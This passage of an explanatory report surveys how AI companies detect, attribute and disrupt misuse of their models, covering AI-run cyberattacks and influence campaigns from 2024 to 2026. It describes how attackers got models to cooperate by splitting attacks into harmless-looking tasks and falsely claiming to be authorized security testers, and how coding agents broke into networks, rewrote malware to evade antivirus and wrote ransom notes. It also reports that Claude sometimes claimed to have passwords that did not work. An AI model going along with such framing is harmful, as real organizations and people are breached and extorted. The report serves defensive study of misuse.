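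Google also owns Mandiant, a security firm that companies hire after a break-in. Evidence from a victim's network can show what an attacker did, which a chatbot's records alone often can't. But in the cases it described from late 2025, Google mainly compared Gemini use with phishing campaigns and malware, and some connections were looser than the one to UNC6418. For example, a Chinese group used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and then included similar targets in a campaign, but Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see it target anyone as a direct result of the research.

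### Grouping accounts

Investigators need to work out which accounts belong together before they can judge the size of an operation, because the number of accounts doesn't show how many people are involved. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Investigators compare several kinds of evidence to link accounts to the same operator. The accounts may connect through the same server, use the same custom software or reuse an unusual set of instructions. They may also have been created within days of each other or be active during the same hours. In one case, 70 fake newsrooms looked independent but shared hosting behind a single deployment, which allowed Anthropic to trace them to one operator's account.

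Some of these links are much stronger evidence than others. Thousands of strangers can use the same commercial VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, so a shared VPN address is weak evidence by itself. A shared private server or an identical internal document is stronger. Accounts can also belong to the same operation without sharing any technical infrastructure. When Anthropic investigated an operation aimed at Iranians, it linked people who had separate accounts partly because they followed the same playbook and used the same AI agent platform.

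If investigators group too few accounts together, part of the operation survives a ban, but if they group too many, they may ban someone whose only connection to the actor is a shared VPN or reseller.

### Why attribution comes with a confidence level

After grouping accounts, investigators try to identify who controls them by looking at language, working hours, technical traces and whatever users reveal about themselves. Claude is blocked in Iran, so Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach it, but they then repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Their documents also carried institutional branding, and public sources confirmed the roles of several people.

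The evidence is usually weaker. OpenAI judged that one group of accounts probably originated in China because its users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland business hours. Neither fact identifies an employer, and someone could fake both.

Investigators who see only part of an operation can also mistake it for another one. Another set of probably Chinese accounts wrote short comments attacking a dissident that looked like the work of Spamouflage, an influence operation OpenAI had already reported. If investigators had seen only these comments, they might have linked the accounts to Spamouflage. But the accounts also wrote long Spanish articles that appeared in Latin American news outlets, some under a byline that named a Chinese company. Anthropic also no longer considers technical sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind a cyberattack, since AI lets individuals do work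 that once needed a skilled team.

An attribution may contain several claims: that certain accounts belong together, that their users are in a particular country, that they work for an organization, and that the organization works for a government. Each claim can be right even if the next is wrong. In one Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients. In another case, involving Uyghurs in Syria, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security.

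In intelligence work, these levels usually describe how good the evidence is, without giving an exact probability. Another company or a government can use them to decide how cautiously to treat the judgment. But a company doesn't need to know an actor's name to enforce its own rules. Anthropic could not identify the organization behind a Chinese anti-torpedo project but banned the account anyway.

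Knowing who runs an operation can still make enforcement more effective. For example, when networks of fake accounts harvest Claude's answers to train rival models, Anthropic tries to identify the organization behind them so that it doesn't have to ban the accounts one at a time.

### Cutting off access

When Anthropic says it disrupted a weapons project, it means it banned every account it could link to the actor, though it may have missed some. The operator of the covert research platform returned within days of a ban and was soon using accounts registered under new identities. OpenAI banned a Philippine marketing company's accounts and believes the company also tried several times to return.

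Anthropic does not say in its six steps who approves a ban. At OpenAI, investigators work with policy, legal, security and engineering colleagues, so the decision may involve people who did not conduct the investigation. Whether to refer a case to the police is a separate decision.

Deciding when to ban an actor is also difficult. A ban during the planning stage can prevent harm, but investigators can then no longer see what the actor is doing, and the actor may move to a service that doesn't monitor for misuse. A late ban may change very little. Anthropic banned a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped the design work but not the finished system, which ran on the customer's own computers with a local model.

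### Choosing what to strengthen

Investigators can turn an actor's habits into an automated detector. The Bangladeshi operator's software, for example, asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic built detectors around the operation's behavior because it expected the operator to return. The operator could respond by changing the batch size. Safeguards teams also need to prioritize among the many habits they see.

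Anthropic developed the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, for this purpose in cyber cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used it to score 832 banned accounts. It adds three components to give a total between 0 and 100:

- **Threat, 0 to 35 points:** how clear the actor's bad intent is, how skilled they are, how they avoid detection and what other intelligence shows about them.
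- **Vulnerability, 0 to 35 points:** how far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest because they can automate actions.
- **Impact, 0 to 30 points:** the actual or possible consequences, based on classifier scores and investigators' judgment.

Claude grades part of the threat component itself, judging technical skill from the actor's requests and use of tools.

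Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks something it needs should fail. But multiplication also makes the whole score zero when one component is zero, even if investigators just don't have evidence for it yet.

Guru and colleagues give two examples of why this would be a mistake. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates an attack program that can spread by itself. In the other, an actor with clear malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but nobody has found a victim.

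In an invented example, the first user scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, and the malware author scores 30, 30 and 0. Adding the components gives totals of 50 and 60, while multiplying them gives zero for both. A less alarming actor with 15 in each component would total 45 by addition, below both. Multiplication would rank that actor above the other two, with a score of about 9 out of 100 if each component is first converted to a fraction of its maximum. Anthropic wants its detection systems to flag the accidental attack program and the unused malware early, so addition suits its purpose better.

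An ARiES score measures how concerning a case is, not the probability of a successful attack. The total can also hide important differences, because an accident and a deliberate attack that both score 50 points call for different responses. The division into 35, 35 and 30 points is a judgment about what matters.

Guru and colleagues tested one part of that judgment by removing technical skill from the score. The ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), so it doesn't depend much on Claude's estimate of skill. This test doesn't validate the other components. The study also included only accounts that had already been banned, so it can't show how many innocent security testers would look dangerous. A company would need to know this before using ARiES to screen all its users.

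### Sharing the findings

Investigators can share technical traces even when they don't know the actor's name. While examining accounts potentially linked to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses where the actors had placed malicious programs. It removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security companies' products can now reliably detect the programs, so the finding protects people who have never used ChatGPT.

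A company has to decide who to share its findings with and how much to reveal. Others may be unable to find the same actor if the company gives too little detail, but the actor can use a published list of servers to see which ones to abandon. Naming people can harm them if the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of researchers, institutions and countries in its biological cases because it did not claim that the scientists intended harm and thought identifying them could put them at risk.

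## What have investigators found in cyberattacks since 2024?

The state hackers that Microsoft and OpenAI exposed in February 2024 asked models for help but did the hacking themselves. Investigators have since found models doing more and more of the work. By summer 2025 a model was running commands inside victims' networks, and by late 2026 an AI system was finding and exploiting some software flaws without human involvement. But most malicious users still want help with preparation, and the companies that publish most of the evidence describe the trend in quite different ways.

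### An extortionist with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal the company calls GTG-2002, short for "Generative Threat Group," its label for an actor who abuses AI. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands, to steal organizations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

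Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped the actor break in and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs so antivirus software would miss them. It also made some decisions, such as which data to take. After a theft, it read the victim's financial records to work out a suitable ransom and wrote a note tailored to that victim. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the actor claimed that all this was authorized security testing.

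Anthropic did not explain how it found the operation. By the time it banned the accounts, the actor had taken sensitive records and left ransom notes on victims' machines, so the ban could only prevent further attacks. Anthropic then began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It also gave partners technical indicators, which are traces such as server addresses that help defenders recognize an attacker.

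Anthropic concluded that one person with an AI agent could now have the impact of a criminal team. The case, which had 17 victims, makes that plausible, but Anthropic had no similar criminal working without AI to compare with, so it is hard to say how many victims there would have been without Claude.

### OpenAI's judgment in October 2025

Two months later, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. It found that actors were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, and it saw no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities.

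In one of three hacking cases that OpenAI described, a Russian-speaking developer used several accounts to work on programs that steal passwords and control other people's computers. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the accounts' users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

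The second case involved Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. The security firm Trellix had already described those attacks. OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the malware used in them.

In the third, Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails and debugged hacking tools. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which strongly links the activity to a known hacking group. The actors seemed competent but not very sophisticated. They discussed encryption in detail with the model but protected their traffic with a simple fixed key.

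OpenAI disabled the accounts in all three cases. It could not verify what the actors had done outside its platform, so it had little basis for saying how far the attacks had gone.

OpenAI and Anthropic also measured different things. OpenAI asked whether a model had given an actor anything unavailable from public sources. GTG-2002's use of a model might not have met that standard either, since breaking in through weak remote access and extorting the victim are old techniques. But a model can do several people's work without telling an attacker anything new. The people in OpenAI's cases also took text or code from a chatbot, while GTG-2002 ran an agent on live networks.

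### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it disclosed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* incorrectly reported at least 30 breaches, which was the number of targets.

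The operators had built a framework that divided an attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked like ordinary security work in isolation, and the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies. An attack went roughly as follows:

1. A person entered a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared code to exploit them.
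3. A person reviewed the results and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, while a person authorized their use on the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched the victim's databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value.
6. A person decided what to take.

In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

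Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests. These peaked at several operations per second, faster than a person could type. But Anthropic did not define a unit of tactical work, so the percentage is best read as "most of it." The estimate also leaves out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about 10 without Claude.

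Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic saw this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. This limited the campaign but came too late for some victims, whose data the group had already taken. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a network.

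### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unhappy with Anthropic's evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators and that the techniques it described were standard and detectable with existing products. A critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said such reports usually contain details such as the internet addresses an attack came from, the tools involved and advice for defenders. The critic argued that outsiders could verify very little without these details.

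Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure. But she said nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and other organizations with which it has agreements, and did not want to publish them. He also gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the probable interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, and although the infrastructure overlap could be much stronger,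 Klein did not give details.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but the groups exposed in 2024 also used a monitored American service for routine work, so GTG-1002 may just have thought that Claude was the best tool available.

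Answering Beaumont's and Easterly's objections would take different evidence. Indicators would let a company check whether GTG-1002 had attacked it, but they couldn't show that Claude had done most of the work. An outsider would need the requests sent to Claude and its answers to check that, and Anthropic holds those. Both objections were fair, but neither is evidence that the campaign did not happen.

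### Malware that calls a model

Google investigated malware as well as Gemini accounts. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware it had seen querying a language model during a real operation. The Russian group APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had used it against Ukraine that June. The program, which Google named PROMPTSTEAL, was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it queried an open-weight model for commands to collect documents and information about the victim's computer, then ran them.

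In the cases disclosed in 2024, the same group had wanted help with basic scripts, but now its malware, PROMPTSTEAL, requested the scripts itself. A competent programmer could easily have written these commands in advance, so PROMPTSTEAL is better evidence of experimentation than of greater power. Google also found PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus products wouldn't recognize it. PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and could not yet break into any systems.

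Attackers can also expose themselves by relying on a model. An Iranian group asked Gemini to help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw mainly productivity gains for attackers and no breakthrough that would fundamentally change the threat. One Chinese actor used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Another, APT31, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyze possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Google had found a tool advertised as running autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in a real attack.

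Anthropic had described such an attack three months earlier, but the two companies may have had different actors on their platforms. Google reported what it saw on its own platform, which doesn't establish what was happening on Claude.

### The first zero-day that Google attributes to AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had found a zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists when attackers start to use it. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password get past the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Several criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once.

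Google discovered the exploit while analyzing the planned campaign and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt it. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. This is one of the few cases in its reports where investigators seem to have intervened before the main harm occurred.

Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no conversations to examine. It inferred AI's role from the exploit code, which contained long explanatory comments, an invented severity score and a textbook layout that is typical of language models. The flaw was also of a type that models are good at noticing. The tool's developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, whereas conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

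On this basis, Google had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence that it helped write the exploit is considerably stronger, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code, which would have had the same comments and layout.

Google also reported that a suspected Chinese actor had deployed two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose their next steps based on what they had learned about the target, with little human supervision. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them, work that Google thought would be impractical to manage without AI.

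### GTG-20006 and the cases of 2026

The most extensive state operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report is Russian. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the actor to the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard. The actor targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defense companies. The actor was especially interested in drones.

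AI was involved at every stage. It researched targets, set up phishing websites, ran commands on victims' systems and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The actor also had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it.

Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers, who must spend time building new tools once their old ones become known. Anthropic thinks AI can now shift this burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory." People still made each targeting decision and stepped in mainly to improve the AI agents' instructions.

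The operation had gone a long way before Anthropic disrupted it. The actor had:

- copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components
- stolen a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart
- taken mail records from at least eight organizations
- stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency
- compromised at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, and used that access to send malware to guests

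Anthropic did not disclose what led it to GTG-20006, so it is unclear from this case whether a classifier, a tip or something else works against such an actor. Detection came late for many of the victims.

Three other cases from the same report involve a criminal collective, a small group of Chinese-speaking hackers and a lone activist.

| Actor | Targets | What the models did | How far it went |
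|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology provider, then published to force payment |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock | Over a dozen possible zero-days in one month, and student data stolen from an education company |
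| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone | 42 organizations, including European political parties, media and think tanks | Built attack tools and ran agents that scouted targets and reviewed code | Internal access to at least 14, and a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement |

The activist's campaign is probably the best support for Anthropic's view that skill no longer reveals who is behind an attack, since one person broke into 14 organizations and also built the search engine. GTG-10007's results need more caution because the figure of over a dozen discoveries in a month counts possible flaws, though the group confirmed some of its discoveries in its own laboratory.

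### What outsiders could check by 2026

In the September report, Anthropic published indicators for GTG-20006 and several criminal groups. These include addresses the attackers connected from and domains they controlled. A ministry or hotel company can search its own records for these, which largely resolves Beaumont's complaint for these actors. The indicators don't cover GTG-1002, so anyone without access to Anthropic's private exchanges still can't check that case.

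Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 also has some outside support. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had described the hotel WiFi method two months earlier, in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft protects many of the computers that such malware targets, so it could observe the method without seeing any activity on Claude. That makes it much less likely that Anthropic misunderstood or exaggerated what happened at the hotels.

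However, Anthropic cites Microsoft's work only for the method of theft and malware delivery. Another group could use the same method, and a report about malware on a guest's phone can't show that Claude helped put it there. Easterly's questions about the model's contribution remain mostly unanswered for GTG-20006 as well, because Anthropic describes the actor's workflows in detail but does not publish the underlying conversations.

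Evidence from victims has made Anthropic's general account more credible. Google's security firm Mandiant investigated a break-in from the second quarter of 2026 in which an apparently criminal attacker took over an organization's cloud systems. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign from those systems. The campaign compromised thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own technical problems and changed addresses without help.

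Critics had doubted this sort of operation in November 2025, but Mandiant learned of this one from an investigation of the victim's systems. The case makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more believable, though Anthropic is still the only source for that campaign's details, including the 80 to 90% figure.

### How autonomous the attacks had become

In September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. The same month, Anthropic described agents that broke into several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing long stretches of unsupervised work and agreed that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Financial Express' *Google report warns of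 AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) also said that human attackers remained involved and were still testing many of the techniques.

In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said we can now assume that all threat actors use AI in some way and have benefited from it. This is his working assumption, and Google has not published a count that would confirm it.

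Google revised its position on autonomy two months later, after finding an exposed server hosting a system called exploit_agent. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system continuously compared software before and after security updates to work out what each update had fixed. It could then write an exploit for the flaw and launch it with no person involved. The server's activity suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

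Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes a system that automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Google distinguished this from an attack that is autonomous from beginning to end, so "fully automated" is too broad in the headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Otto identifies the operators as Russian speakers. Google also found scripts on the server for exploring a network after a break-in.

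Google found exploit_agent through a server that its operators had left exposed. The operators ran some of their models on their own machines, so an AI company's threat intelligence team that watched only the company's own accounts could have seen at most part of the operation.

Ready-made attack frameworks are spreading. Anthropic found several actors using PentAGI, a public framework that lets agents test and exploit systems. Google tracked a customized version that scanned organizations across Asia from late August to early October 2026. On November 13 the FBI warned about another framework, ARTEX, which criminals had used since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other targets, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). These tools work fast but leave recognizable traces in network traffic that defenders can look for,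 though Google expects this to change as the tools improve.

### How typical these cases are

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable, and it says they are not typical. Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts whose records were detailed enough to match with techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Automated safeguards had identified some of the accounts, and threat intelligence investigators had identified others.

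Most of these users wanted help before an attack. About two-thirds, or 560, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one system to another inside a victim's network. These 54 averaged 56.4 out of 100 on ARiES, Anthropic's score for how concerning a case is, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The score takes account of how far the model enables harm, which probably explains some of the gap.

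The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work but acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

An invented example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 malicious accounts are active in each half of the year, and that 500 of them are always medium risk or higher. In the first half Anthropic catches 50% of the low-risk accounts and 25% of the riskier ones:

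125 ÷ (125 + 250) ≈ 33%.

In the second half it still catches 50% of the low-risk accounts but now catches 64% of the riskier ones:

320 ÷ (320 + 250) ≈ 56%.

The share rises exactly as in the study, although the attackers haven't changed. For this to happen, detection of the riskier accounts had to become about two and a half times as good, with no improvement for the others. That would be a large gain in six months, so better detection alone is a somewhat implausible explanation. A smaller gain could still explain much of the rise.

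Users' requests also changed. Searches for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This could reflect a real move toward live attacks, or the team could have become better at spotting activity inside networks. The figures come from the same 832 accounts, and the requirement for detailed records could have skewed the sample toward users who gave Claude long, hands-on tasks.

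GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how its agents linked the techniques into a continuous attack and chose the next step themselves. ATT&CK had no entry for that behavior, so an analyst who ranked accounts by number of techniques would not have distinguished the campaign from many ordinary ones.

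## What have investigators found in propaganda, fraud and surveillance?

Influence operations are covert attempts to sway opinion by hiding who is speaking. They are easier to investigate than hacking because propagandists have to publish their material, while hackers try to hide the files they steal. An AI company can compare what an account generated with what later appeared online, and get some idea of how many people saw it. Fraud is usually less public and surveillance hardly public at all, so investigators of those cases rely more on what the user typed.

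### Tracing public text to an account

Investigators can start from an account and search the web for its output. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, they examined accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had generated batches of English comments, and investigators found exact matches posted on X and Telegram by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

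Operators sometimes edit the model's text, so a search for the exact wording can miss it. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em dashes, probably to hide that AI had written it. Another operator's article appeared on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes missing and the text garbled.

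One short comment could match by chance, but several matches from the same batch are strong evidence that the text came from that account. The matches don't show who posted the text. For example, OpenAI could not establish how the Rybar user's comments reached the accounts that published them.

An AI company may also see an operation earlier than a social media company does, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Once the campaign is live, Anthropic relies on public reporting, online research and data from other companies to learn what happened.

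### Actor, behavior and content

OpenAI's case studies separately describe who is behind an operation, how they behave and what content they generate, then assess the impact. This separation is useful because the content alone may look legitimate.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts in China that generated comments saying AI data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills. X accounts posted the comments alongside links to genuine news stories. An American could honestly write the same comments, but this was an influence operation because the people behind it posed as Americans and probably worked for a company with Chinese provincial government clients. OpenAI has a stake in the data center debate, but it acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

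The Rybar case shows how much behavior can matter to an operation's success. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets had different wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the size of each account's following mattered more than the use of AI.

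Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, had similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help produce content but did not solve the harder problem of getting it to people in a credible way.

### Measuring reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale from the Brookings Institution that measures how far content spreads beyond where it started.

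| Category | Typical evidence | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to a real audience | Chinese posts attacking US tariffs and technology policy (OpenAI) |
| 2 | Several platforms, but still no spread to a real audience | About 70 fake newsrooms run by a French advertising agency (Anthropic) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Publication in mainstream media | Articles by a fictitious academic on African news sites (OpenAI) |
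| 5 | Public comment by politicians | A Russian campaign in Latin America (OpenAI) |

OpenAI has not reported an operation in Category 6.

The scale's categories don't measure how many followers a campaign has or whether it changed anyone's mind. Rybar has a huge following but is in Category 3 because OpenAI did not see mainstream news outlets pick up its content. The campaign with the fictitious academic is in Category 4, although its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

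View counts can be fake. Anthropic found an Istanbul technology company selling an election manipulation platform for Malaysia, with around a thousand fake X accounts. A setting controlled how many artificial views each target would get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

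The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont." OpenAI's investigators found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October. The posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, so the investigators could not match them with stored answers. But the hashtag was rare, and the user had described the campaign before the hashtag appeared, so the user was probably not just taking credit for someone else's work. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it would not have seen the status report.

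The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations." Other reports from the same account described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could check some of these claims. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian, for example, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm a claim that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

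By the user's own count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly credible because operators have little reason to understate their success. Investigators also found that no video on one YouTube channel attacking Takaichi had more than four views. They probably missed some posts, since the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

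### Borrowed credibility

Other operators tried to look like trustworthy institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts promoting the institute and traced them to ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia.

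The institute's website had a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles attributed to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models. Most of the operation's social media posts had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3.

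Outsiders could check much of this without access to ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that one listed expert denied any association with the institute and that others had died before it existed. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the site listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the site.

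The Russian connection is harder to verify. The institute rejected the accusations and argued that other people's use of its work did not prove cooperation. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian operators were related to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute. However, accounts under the institute's name had posted text that the Russian operators generated, which is much stronger evidence of a connection than outsiders citing its publications.

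In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that used a front organization called the Social Research Center. Someone using the false name Mia Clark hired and paid researchers in Latin America to work for the center. The researchers apparently did not know that Russians controlled it. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center, many containing original research.

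The same operators reached politicians through a hoax in Peru:

1. They posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
2. At least one school held such an event, and a Peruvian outlet reported it.
3. A Polish news report followed.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

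KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Generating fake material with AI was a minority of the workload. The reports helped OpenAI find out what the operators had done, but investigators could not take them at face value. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

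OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5, the first it has rated that high. None of the operations in its first influence report, in May 2024, rose above Category 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use*. The higher rating is weak evidence that AI has made propaganda more effective, because the Peruvian hoax depended on impersonation and on news outlets repeating the story.

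The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists, then used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles under the false names. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that Instagram's transparency information placed one supposedly American writer's account in Iran. OpenAI thought the operators might be a for-hire company, but could not identify it.

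The articles put the campaign in Category 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The campaign's social media comments got little engagement. This contrast is more evidence that a real outlet's audience was more useful to the operators than a large supply of text.

### What low reach says about detection

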